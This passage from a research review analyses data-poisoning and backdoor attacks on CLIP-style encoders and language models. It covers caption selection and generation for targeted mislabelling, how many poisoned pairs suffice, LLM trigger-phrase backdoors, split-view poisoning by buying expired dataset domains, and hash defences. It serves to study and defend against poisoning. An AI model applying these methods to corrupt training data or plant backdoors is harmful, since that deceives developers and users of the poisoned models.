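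If the pictures have labels, an attacker can choose captions by label instead of by word. For their attack on searches for sheep, Yang, He and colleagues took 25 pictures labelled "sheep" and used all five captions of each. This brings in captions that mention only lambs, but it can also bring in captions that don't mention the labelled object at all. They found captions such as "Two girls in pink and blue outfits" on pictures with labels other than "person". On COCO, where one picture often shows several kinds of object, they picked one kind at random as the label, somewhat favouring those that appear more often. Some of their "boat" captions may therefore have had little to do with boats, which could partly explain why the attack did worse on COCO.

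In a backdoor attack, the captions can be true. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper about a defence, uses "banana" as the target word. In most of its test attacks, the researchers put a trigger on 1,500 random pictures from CC3M and replaced their captions with a stand-in caption for bananas. In one, they put the trigger only on pictures whose captions already contained the word, and left the captions unchanged. Targeted poisoning cannot use true captions, because its purpose is to attach a wrong word to a picture.

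For the same reason, targeted poisoning needs some control over which caption goes with which picture. If a published index fixes the captions, an attacker can still choose among them, as Carlini and colleagues did. *FAIRP* (2026) assumes a more restricted attacker, who has no control over the paired captions, and targets systems that look up pictures before answering a question. Its attack alters pictures so that the system retrieves them, while keeping the captions that a model generates from them accurate. This would not help targeted poisoning, because an accurate caption would only strengthen the picture's correct label.

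### Prompt templates

Carlini and Terzis's other method needs no corpus. The attacker simply puts the target word into OpenAI's 80 templates for ImageNet:

$$C = \{T_1(w), T_2(w), \dots, T_{80}(w)\}$$

For a smaller attack the attacker uses some of the 80, and for a larger one repeats them.

These captions are well suited to a classifier that averages the same 80 texts. They also avoid many keyword search errors, since "a photo of an apple" cannot be about a pineapple. Some words are still ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the lifting machine called a crane, and "a photo of a crane" fits both.

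Carlini and Terzis note that the method assumes extra knowledge. The templates are public, but the attacker has to guess that people will use them, with the same word, on the trained model. Users have reason to change the wording, since Parashar and colleagues raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.7% to 65.8% by replacing class names with their most common synonyms. A picture that training has moved close to "a photo of a cash machine" would probably, though not certainly, also end up near "a photo of an ATM".

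The templates also vary less than you would expect from their number. *ToxicTextCLIP* prints the full list, which includes "a tattoo of a {label}", "the origami {label}" and "a jpeg corrupted photo of a {label}". Most are identical to another template except for "a" or "the". Without these words and "my", there are 40 phrasings, and almost none of them mention a place, a person or another object. In an attack with 512 image-caption pairs, the largest that Carlini and Terzis tried, each template would appear six or seven times.

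Variety matters because it makes the photo's embedding move instead of the captions' embeddings. In the spring model of the previous section, repeating $m$ different captions cannot move the photo past $90m/(m+1)$ degrees. This limit is 45° for one caption, 88° for 40 and 89° for 80. On this estimate, repeating the templates weakens the attack only slightly, unless it uses only a handful of them.

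Repetition may also be less of a problem here because the repeated caption can be the text that the classifier uses for "apple". In the model, repeating one ordinary caption four times left the photo at 40° and the caption at 50°, so the photo was still too far from the classifier's apple texts at 90°. If the repeated caption is the classifier's text for "apple", the photo is only 10° from it and 40° from the bicycle texts, so the label is "apple". With templates, a zero-shot attack can therefore succeed even if much of the movement is in the text rather than the photo. A linear probe would be harder to fool in this way because it ignores the texts.

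The source of the captions affects how to read the best-known result in the field, the 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis don't give separate results for their two methods of choosing captions. They write that for backdoors they "no longer use" captions that assume knowledge of the templates, which implies that the targeted attacks used them, at least in part. But Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who took their own captions from the training data, list the paper among those that did the same. If the three pairs used templates, an attacker who relied on keyword search might need more pairs. Still, the linear-probe results show that the photo's embedding moved in the targeted attacks too.

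### Selecting captions by their background

A caption can use the right word in the right sense and still be a poor choice because of everything else in it. *ToxicTextCLIP* (NeurIPS 2025) is based on this idea. One of its examples of an ordinary caption is "people watch the zebras from the deck of the tent". The word "zebras" does refer to the animals here, but the people, the deck and the tent pull both the caption and the target photo away from other texts about zebras.

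The method looks for captions whose background fits the target class. It starts with a pool of captions about that class and uses a public CLIP model to compare texts and pictures. The researchers used OpenAI's CLIP, whose image encoder differed from that of the model under attack, so the attacker doesn't need access to the attacked model.

To find a caption's background, the method removes every possible combination of words, up to a set number, and scores each remainder. A ten-word caption has 385 possible remainders if up to four words are removed. The score is the remainder's similarity to the caption's original picture minus its similarity to the class, which is represented by the average embedding of many filled-in templates. The remainder with the highest score still describes the picture but has as little as possible to do with the class name, and the method treats it as the background.

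The method then ranks the captions by how similar their backgrounds are to the class. Although it has just picked the remainder that is least like the class relative to the picture, some backgrounds still fit the class after the class words are removed. Two more invented captions, "a zebra grazing on the savannah" and "a zebra costume at a birthday party", show the difference. Without the word "zebra", "grazing on the savannah" is still close to texts about zebras and "costume at a birthday party" is not, so the first caption would rank higher.

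The ranking should also remove many captions that use the word in the wrong sense, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Without the word "Apple", for example, a caption about a laptop on an office desk has little to do with fruit. The paper gives "bucket" and "hare" as classes with poor backgrounds, because more than half of the captions for each had a background similarity below 60%. Some of the poor fit may come from unrelated captions, since a keyword search can also match "bucket list" and the "hare" in "share".

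### Generating more captions

Selection alone may leave too few captions, because many classes are rare in a corpus of ordinary size. *ToxicTextCLIP* therefore uses the best captions as starting points for new ones. It mixes some of the picture's embedding into the caption's embedding and passes the result to a text decoder, a small model trained to turn embeddings into sentences. The decoder also receives information about the parts of the picture, so that the new sentence stays close to what a photo could show.

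The decoder produces several sentences at once, many of them nearly the same. A filter then builds the final set one sentence at a time, always adding the candidate that shares the fewest words with those already chosen. The new captions go back into the pool, and the procedure repeats.

For "refrigerator", an ordinary caption in the paper describes a girl leaning on an open refrigerator. Its similarity to the class is 75.3, on a scale where 100 appears to be a perfect match. The generated caption, which puts the refrigerator in a kitchen with dish cabinets on either side, scores 87.7. For "zebra", the caption with the tent scores 72.4, and a generated one about striped zebras on grasslands scores 80.2.

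Generated captions are also more predictable to a language model than the original web texts. Their average perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, was 409, compared with 755 for the web texts. The researchers attribute the difference to the redundancy and bad grammar of web captions.

### How much the selected captions helped

The targeted poisoning test used the set-up from the previous section, with 24 target images, 35 captions for each, and a million training pairs from either CC3M or YFCC15M. The researchers picked the images and their false ImageNet classes at random. The candidate captions came from CC12M, a larger dataset related to CC3M, so the attacker did not need the victim's training data. The 24 attacks together used 840 poisoned pairs, or about 0.08% of the data.

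*ToxicTextCLIP* compares its method with an attack by Yang, He and colleagues, which uses captions about the target class without ranking or rewriting them. It also tests each half of its own method alone. None of these runs used a defence.

| Captions | CC3M: images given the attacker's label | YFCC15M: images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, He and colleagues' method | 15 of 24 (62.50%) | 16 of 24 (66.67%) |
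| selection only | 20 of 24 (83.33%) | 19 of 24 (79.17%) |
| generation only | 21 of 24 (87.50%) | 20 of 24 (83.33%) |
| selection and generation | 23 of 24 (95.83%) | 22 of 24 (91.67%) |

The paper's text and results table disagree about the two middle figures for CC3M. The results table lists 87.50% for generation alone, but the text gives that figure for selection alone. The table above follows the results table, which is more likely to be right because generation alone also beat selection alone on YFCC15M, where the text and table agree. The discrepancy matters little because the two methods differ by only one image on each dataset.

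The small number of images also limits the main comparison. The rise from 62.50% to 95.83% is eight more images out of 24. If each image counts as an independent trial, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about a 1% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed on CC3M, and about 7% on YFCC15M. Better captions very probably help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

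The models also classified ordinary test images poorly. When trained on YFCC15M, the clean model labelled only 11% correctly, and the one poisoned with *ToxicTextCLIP* labelled 9%. When trained on CC3M, they labelled 33.4% and 32.2% correctly. A larger model trained on more data might respond differently to the choice of captions.

The paper's word-side backdoor, in which a trigger in a caption brings up photos of boats, backs up the value of selection. With the rare letter combination as the trigger and CC3M as the training data, the share of test captions for which a boat photo came first was:

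| Captions | Boat photo ranked first |
|---|---|
| random | 72.13% |
| generation only | 65.26% |
| selection only | 81.32% |
| selection and generation | 92.66% |

Generation without selection did worse than random captions here. The decoder probably keeps the flaws in the caption it starts from, so a poor caption leads to more poor ones. With a whole sentence as the trigger, generation alone improved the figure from 64.41% to 78.91%, but selection alone reached 91.34%.

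Better captions also improved Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor attack, raising the share of first-place results from 79.27% to 85.73%.

### What makes a caption useful

The best evidence that varied captions help comes from a comparison in *ToxicTextCLIP* that changed only how the decoder's sentences were chosen. With a standard search for the most probable sentences, 56% of the two-word sequences in the captions were unique, and the attack worked on 18 of 24 images. A search that favours different sentences raised these figures to 60% and 20 images, and adding the filter against shared words raised them to 97% and 23 images. The filter with the standard search gave 22 images, so the filter accounted for most of the improvement. Both backdoors improved in the same order.

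This experiment is close to the one missing from Carlini and Terzis's argument about diverse captions, but it compares similar captions with varied ones and does not include a single caption repeated many times. The difference between 18 and 23 images could be due to chance, though the backdoor results make that less likely.

At this number of captions, however, a fitting background seems to matter at least as much as variety. The repetitive generated captions worked on 18 images, while the ordinary captions in Yang, He and colleagues' method worked on only 15, even though they came from many writers and were presumably quite varied.

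Requiring captions to use the word in the right sense has the weakest direct evidence, since none of these papers compares a caption set full of wrong senses with a clean one. The argument for it is based on the geometry and on the fact that a wrong sense usually comes with a wrong background. The requirement should matter most for words like "apple" or "crane", where the wrong captions are similar to one another.

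Testing filled-in templates as captions would help to sort this out. They have almost no background to conflict with the class, and *ToxicTextCLIP* uses their average to represent the class. By the paper's reasoning, they should be very strong captions, limited only by their lack of variety. The researchers used the templates only to rank other captions, so it is hard to know how much an attacker gains from a selector and a decoder over 80 sentences that anyone can copy. The researchers also tested only English captions, and they expect that results could differ for specialised material such as medical or satellite images, where people write captions in another style.

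## How many poisoned pairs are needed

The main evidence on how few poisoned pairs an attacker needs comes from Carlini and Terzis.

### Three pairs in three million

For each attack, the researchers picked a random target image and a random ImageNet class as the false label. They planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs in CC3M or YFCC15M and trained CLIP from scratch for 30 epochs, with its default ResNet-50 image encoder. They then checked which label a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe gave the target image. Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on YFCC15M. Each model could include attacks on several images, which saved a lot of computing because the whole experiment needed only 32 models.

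With three poisoned pairs among CC3M's three million, the zero-shot classifier returned the attacker's label 40% of the time. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would return it 0.1% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs among YFCC15M's 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. These rates are rough. If each rate comes from 32 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 58% for CC3M and about 10% to 37% for YFCC15M.

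An attacker who needs one particular photo to get one particular label would therefore want more than three pairs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the attack with about 230, or 0.01% of the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. The poisoned pairs matched one random photo with captions containing "banana". They report 100% success in getting the photo labeled "banana" with both a ResNet-50 encoder and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but they seem to have tried only one photo.

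Earlier attacks on other kinds of training needed far more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis say an attacker had to poison about 1% of the data for supervised learning and 0.1% for semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the examples have labels. In a dataset the size of CC3M, that would be 30,000 and 3,000 examples.

Part of this gap comes from differences in what the attackers were allowed to do. The 1% figure is for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned picture keeps a correct label to get past human reviewers. In the semi-supervised attack, the poison went into the unlabelled data, where the attacker cannot state a label. An attacker who poisons web data can write a false caption. If the attacker could also choose false labels in a supervised attack on one photo, that attack might need just as few examples, because there is no text encoder that could change instead of the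 image model.

### Why so few are enough

Carlini and Terzis attribute the low numbers to overfitting. Neural networks fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and this gap is larger for contrastive models than for supervised classifiers. Overfitting is enough for a targeted attack because the user later shows the model the same photo it was trained on. A backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen, which may be why it requires more poisoned pairs.

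Over 30 epochs, three poisoned pairs appear 90 times in total, spread over about 88,000 batches. Each appearance has a large effect because the loss pulls a photo and its paired caption together with a force proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that caption. The pull is weak for a clean pair that the model has already learned, since $p is fairly high. A poisoned pair starts with $p$ near zero, so it gets almost the full pull until the model has memorised it.

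Between exposures to the poisoned pairs, little undoes their effect on the photo except training on similar photos. A famous photo should be harder to attack, since the web has many copies of it with correct captions. Carlini and Terzis didn't test this, and they kept the number of epochs fixed. With three poisoned pairs, training for one epoch would give three exposures in total instead of 90, which might not be enough.

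### Count or share

If an attack requires poisoning 0.0001% of the pairs in a dataset, an attacker would need about 5,850 pairs in LAION-5B and three in CC3M. If it instead requires a fixed number of pairs, larger datasets offer no protection and may be easier targets because they draw on more of the web.

Carlini and Terzis tested this for backdoors only. Training on more than three million pairs would have cost too much, so they made the dataset smaller instead. They also replaced the success rate with a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, which compares how similar pictures are to one another with and without the trigger patch:

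$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with the patch} - \text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}$$

Two ordinary pictures had an average similarity of about 0.1. After an attack that poisoned 0.01% of the data, two patched pictures had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation. Each result is an average over eight models.

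| Poisoned examples | 50,000 in total | 1 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6%, full effect | 0.03%, full effect | 0.01%, full effect |
| 75 | 0.15%, full effect | 0.0075%, full effect | 0.0025%, about half the effect |

With 300 poisoned examples, their share of the dataset could fall by a factor of 60 without weakening the backdoor. With 75, the backdoor was just as strong in datasets of up to a million examples but weaker at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis conclude that above a threshold number of poisoned examples, the dataset can grow without hurting the attack. Judging by the results with 75, however, that threshold seems to depend on the size of the dataset.

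The count probably matters so much because it determines how often the model trains on the poison. Training on 300 poisoned pairs for 30 epochs gives 9,000 exposures, regardless of the amount of clean data. A high share of poisoned pairs can even weaken a targeted attack. If two pairs with the same photo land in the same batch, the loss treats each caption as a mismatch for the other pair's copy of the photo and pushes that caption and copy apart. This rarely happens in a dataset of millions, but it could happen often in a small test.

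Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes reached a z-score of 5.4 and sometimes only 0.3, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This fits the idea that the model has to memorise the poison, but size is not the only factor. ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-50, yet Huang and colleagues found it harder to attack with several of the triggers they tested. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a trigger that slightly warps the picture worked 83.8% of the time on ResNet-50 and 12.2% on ViT-B/16. But a faint overlay of a cartoon cat worked better on ViT-B/16 (95.8%) than on ResNet-50 (75.9%).

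For targeted poisoning, nobody seems to have run the equivalent test, with a fixed number of pairs in datasets of increasing size. The available results come from different experiments:

| Training data | Pairs per target image | Share of the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, 1 million pairs (*ToxicTextCLIP*, ordinary captions) | 35 | 0.0035% | 15 of 24 images |
| CC3M, 2.3 million pairs (Huang and colleagues) | about 230 | 0.01% | one photo, with both encoders |
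| CC3M, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC15M, 15 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 images |

Neither the number of poisoned pairs nor their share of the training data explains the differences between these results on its own. If only the number mattered, 15 pairs in YFCC15M should have worked better than three in CC3M, and a thousand in LAION-400M should have worked almost every time. The baseline in *ToxicTextCLIP* poisoned 35 times as large a share of the data as the three-pair attack, but its success rate was only about 1.5 times as high.

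The experiments differ in captions, training settings and data quality, so some of the inconsistency in their results means little. Even with the same share of poisoned pairs, 0.01%, Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor succeeded 50% of the time, while Huang and colleagues' version, which used prompt templates as captions, succeeded 100% of the time.

The most plausible explanation is that targeted poisoning also has a threshold, and that three or 15 pairs are close enough to it that extra clean data still weakens the attack, as it did for the backdoor with 75 examples. If so, an attack on a web-scale dataset would need more than three pairs, and the LAION-400M result suggests that for some images it may need more than a thousand.

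Several hundred similar pairs can also end up in training data by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 pictures of nearly the same birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. They made up about 0.03% of the data. From a model trained on CC3M, the researchers reconstructed a cake-like pattern that made 92% of ImageNet pictures match that caption. They got 99% with a publicly released model trained on a larger related dataset. As a check, they ran the same procedure twice for "great white shark" and got 45% and 13%. The check was a little unfair because they started the cake pattern from a real cake picture and the shark patterns from random noise.

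### A near-constant number in language models

The largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data was done on text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish, and then checked whether the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger.

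The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Larger models usually train on more text, which dilutes the poison, but they may also learn better from few examples, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined how well the attack worked. They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

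A "near-constant" requirement could still grow somewhat with model size. If it rose from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, attacks would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. A large increase is less likely, because the backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in all sizes. The experiment does rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the data.

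The general idea probably carries over to CLIP. Clean data contains little about a particular trigger phrase or a single photo, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model learns about them. Souly and colleagues also found that each poisoned document had less effect when the poison was packed densely into batches. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, which would fit the role of exposures in CLIP.

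The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to image-caption pairs. It comes from a backdoor attack whose trigger phrase resembled nothing in the clean text, whereas a bicycle photo resembles thousands of others. A poisoned document also averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it gave the model many predictions to learn from, while a caption gives it one comparison in each direction, from image to caption and from caption to image. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

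For an attacker who wants to damage a model's general quality, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

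The constant $C$ and the exponent $a$ both changed with model size and during training. Every clean example weakens this kind of attack, because it teaches the model the skill the attacker wants to spoil.

### Encoders with other losses

Some newer encoders don't use CLIP's loss. Google's SigLIP judges separately whether each image and caption in the batch match, whereas CLIP makes the captions in a batch compete for each image. The difference should be small for a poisoned pair, because SigLIP's loss also pulls together a pair labeled as a match with a force proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model gives to "match". SigLIP's loss also has no term for whether the caption is true.

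There is little direct evidence on how many poisoned pairs are needed, and the number needed to mislabel one photo in a SigLIP model trained from scratch is unknown. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained CLIP and SigLIP models on poisoned pairs, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time on CLIP and 99% on SigLIP. The only model the paper trained from scratch was a CLIP model, on about 50,000 pairs.

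### Generative models

Generative vision-language models take in a picture and write text about it. Researchers have published many attacks on them, but almost all of these attacks poison a later, much smaller training stage than the one that uses image-caption pairs from the web.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks. In the first, the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a surfboard. A classifier scores how strongly each training picture shows the object, and the attacker adds a fixed phrase to the captions of the highest-scoring pictures. The trained model then adds the phrase whenever a picture shows a surfboard. The second attack alters the model's internal representation of concepts during training, so that it calls a cat a dog even though the training data contains no poisoned examples of cats.

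Both attacks take place during fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues took three existing models, BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and trained only the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model. They used small datasets for captioning and for answering questions about pictures. They also assume that the attacker has access to the training process, and the first attack uses this access to give poisoned examples extra weight in the loss. The number of poisoned examples used in such an attack is therefore weak evidence of how many pairs an attacker would need if they could only plant them on the web.

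Results from 2026 have the same limit. In *Phantasia* (2026), which fine-tuned models with a backdoor, raising the number of poisoned samples from 1,000 to 3,000 increased success only from 73.07% to 73.27% in question answering and from 20.42% to 20.51% in captioning. This levelling off resembles the threshold in CLIP, but the smallest number tested was 1,000, so the minimum could be much lower. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), which attacks fine-tuning for image search, success kept rising with the number of poisoned samples. Small, carefully computed changes to the pictures raised it further, so the number needed also depends on how well the attacker makes each sample. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks a later stage, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

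*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 19 attacks to test a filter. Nine were on generative models, and all nine poisoned fine-tuning or instruction tuning. It reproduced Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP only at a small scale, on 100,000 pairs from CC3M.

A poisoned photo might still affect a generative model that uses a CLIP-style image encoder, much as it affected the linear probes. But many generative models read the encoder's features for separate parts of the picture instead of the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions, and the false label may be weaker in those features. None of these papers tests whether three, 300 or 3,000 web pairs would make such a model describe a bicycle as an apple.

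## Poisoning a corpus whose captions cannot be changed

An attacker who targets a published list such as LAION-400M can change the picture at a listed address but not its caption. In a paper at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Carlini and colleagues tested whether targeted poisoning still works under this restriction.

Their attacker cannot add addresses to the list or remove them, and has no help from the people who maintain the dataset or the download software. Let $c_i$ be the caption listed for address $i$, and let $S$ be the set of addresses that the attacker controls. For a target image $x'$ and a target word $w$, the largest possible poison set is

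$$P = \{(x', c_i) : i \in S \text{ and } c_i \text{ contains } w\}$$

This attacker cannot write captions or fill in templates. The attack depends on gaining control of enough addresses whose captions already contain the word.

### Split-view poisoning

Control of an address can be cheap because web domain owners only rent their names and have to keep renewing them. If an owner stops paying, the registration eventually lapses, and anyone can then register the name and decide what every address on it returns. The dataset still lists the old addresses, so people who download it afterwards get the new owner's pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainers and its later users get different views of the same address.

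The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since the false picture stays up for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. LAION's own similarity filter doesn't catch the false picture, because it ran on the original before the swap. The attack does need a public list, so it would not have worked on OpenAI's unreleased training data for CLIP. It also affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain.

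Criminals had already bought expired domains for other purposes, such as taking over the email accounts attached to them or spreading malware through abandoned code libraries. An attacker could also hack a website or tamper with unencrypted downloads, but Carlini and colleagues measured only what an attacker could buy.

### How much of the data was for sale

The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. A domain counted as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains that speculators were holding for resale, since buying those is often slow and expensive. They calculated what share of each dataset's images somebody could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the lowest price per image first.

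| Dataset | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number buyable | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| CC12M | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 | not given |
| LAION-400M | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 | at least 7 |

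COYO-700M is a dataset from the Korean company Kakao Brain, and LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B. The fourth column is the minimum share multiplied by the size of each dataset.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images Carlini and colleagues counted in the dataset. But the captions on those images cover many subjects, and only images whose captions mention the target word are useful for a targeted attack.

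Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains, between 3.7% and 6.5% for three collections of celebrity faces from 2010 to 2015. But when Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, somebody could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Kakao Brain had taken nearly a year to collect the data, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

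Split-view poisoning can only affect people who haven't downloaded the images yet. To see how many people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server returned a "not found" message for every image, so they didn't poison anything. They counted a full download when one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for those images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses anyone who splits a download across several machines.

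The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, by checking for domains that had new owners and now returned different images. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, where a speculator returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, although 183 million of its images had changed. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale, but the LAION-400M comparison ended in August 2022, before the researchers published the method.

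### The LAION-400M experiment

Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet labels that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images hosted on cheap domains that were for sale. A rare word may not appear in that many. For "apple", they took 1,000 image-caption pairs with the word in the caption and replaced every image with the same unrelated picture, which a model wouldn't normally label as an apple. They did the same for the other nine labels, with a different picture for each. The researchers changed only their own copy of the dataset, but buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000.

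The same copy also contained the attack that paired ten harmless pictures with captions marked as unsafe. This attack targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter blocks a picture if its CLIP embedding is too similar to any entry on a list of unwanted concepts, mostly sexual ones. The researchers again stayed within a budget of $1,000 for domains.

They then trained a single CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on all of LAION-400M for 32 epochs, using 16 GPUs and batches of 3,072 pairs. They ran all 20 attacks on this one model because training CLIP on this much data is expensive. Together the attacks replaced about 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the dataset.

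The zero-shot classifier gave six of the ten target images the intended label. Each attack used 1,000 of the 408 million image-caption pairs, or 0.00025%, as in the paper's main text. The appendix mistakenly gives 0.000025%, which would be only about 100 images.

The attack clearly works, but its success rate is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs from about 31% to 83%, and even this interval treats the ten targets as independent, although they shared one training run. Carlini and colleagues didn't try fewer images, so 100 might have been enough for some targets. They also didn't try more, which the four failures might have needed.

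The failures are a little surprising given how often the model trained on the poison. Over 32 epochs it trained on each target image 32,000 times, compared with 90 times in Carlini and Terzis's attack with three pairs. One possible reason is that the captions were too similar. A cheap domain with many pictures is likely to be something like an old online shop, where many captions have nearly the same wording, so a thousand captions from a few such sites could be less varied than a thousand from all over the web. This is a guess, since the researchers don't describe the captions or report how many domains they came from.

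Replacing the images also removes the real apple photos, which helped the earlier attacks by holding the captions in place. Without this pull, the captions in the spring model would all move to the bicycle photo, the photo would stay where it was, and the attack would fail however many captions it used. Six of the attacks succeeded anyway, probably because many other captions in LAION-400M pair the same words with correct pictures, and this limits how far the text encoder can move the attacker's captions.

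In the second attack, the filter flagged nine of the ten harmless pictures. (The main text gives "above 90%", but the figure is exactly 90%.) This task was probably easier because a picture only had to be close to any one of several concepts, while in the first attack it had to be closer to "apple" than to 999 other classes. With only ten pictures in each attack, though, the difference between six and nine could easily be due to chance.

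The filter result also needs a control, because Carlini and colleagues don't report how many harmless pictures their version of the filter flagged without poisoning. Stable Diffusion's filter normally uses a different CLIP model, and a similarity threshold that suits one model may be too strict for another. In practice, the attack would affect only a filter that uses a CLIP model trained on the poisoned data.

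### Hashes and their cost

A dataset's maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different code. If they publish $h_i = H(x_i)$ for the original image $x_i$, a user who later receives $x_i'$ from the same address can calculate $H(x_i')$ and discard the image if the two hashes differ. With a secure function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different image with the same hash.

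Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the attack before publishing. CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check images against these hashes to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Published hashes help only if users check them. Two of the face datasets had hashes before the study, but neither had an official download program. The researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. img2dataset calculates a SHA-256 hash of every image by default, but compares it with a published hash only if the user turns that option on.

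Many users have a good reason to leave hash checking off. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with what the same URLs returned in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Checking hashes would have removed the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled roughly 2,600 images in this dataset, so the check would have discarded nearly 700 images for every one the attacker could have changed.

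Using a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can alter a false picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes give little protection against a deliberate attack.

The conference reviewers questioned whether split-view poisoning is a new vulnerability. They accepted the paper for its measurements and for showing that the attack is practical, but objected that the attack works only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent". They also wanted more discussion of defences and of whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale.

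In their reply, Carlini and colleagues agreed that the protection was missing but said the same was true of every large dataset from the past decade. They compared the attack to SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases that remains a problem because programmers don't always use the known defence. They noted that three more datasets without hashes had come out since they first published the attack. They also wrote that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hash check optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

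The reply is convincing on the main point, since people won't by default use a defence that removes two thirds of a dataset. But it overstates how universal the problem was. For example, *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, with a column of SHA-256 hashes described as a "Safeguard for data poisoning".

### Datasets and official advice since 2023

LAION, the non-profit that publishes the LAION datasets, withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child abuse images in it. LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It lists about 5.5 billion pairs of image links and captions, and users must give contact details and accept conditions to get it. LAION added no new links, so they all date from 2022 or earlier.

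LAION calculated hashes for the original dataset in early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' study, and later used them to find and remove the illegal images. Users of Re-LAION-5B can check their downloads against the same hashes. A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since early 2023, so an image that somebody replaced before then would still pass the check.

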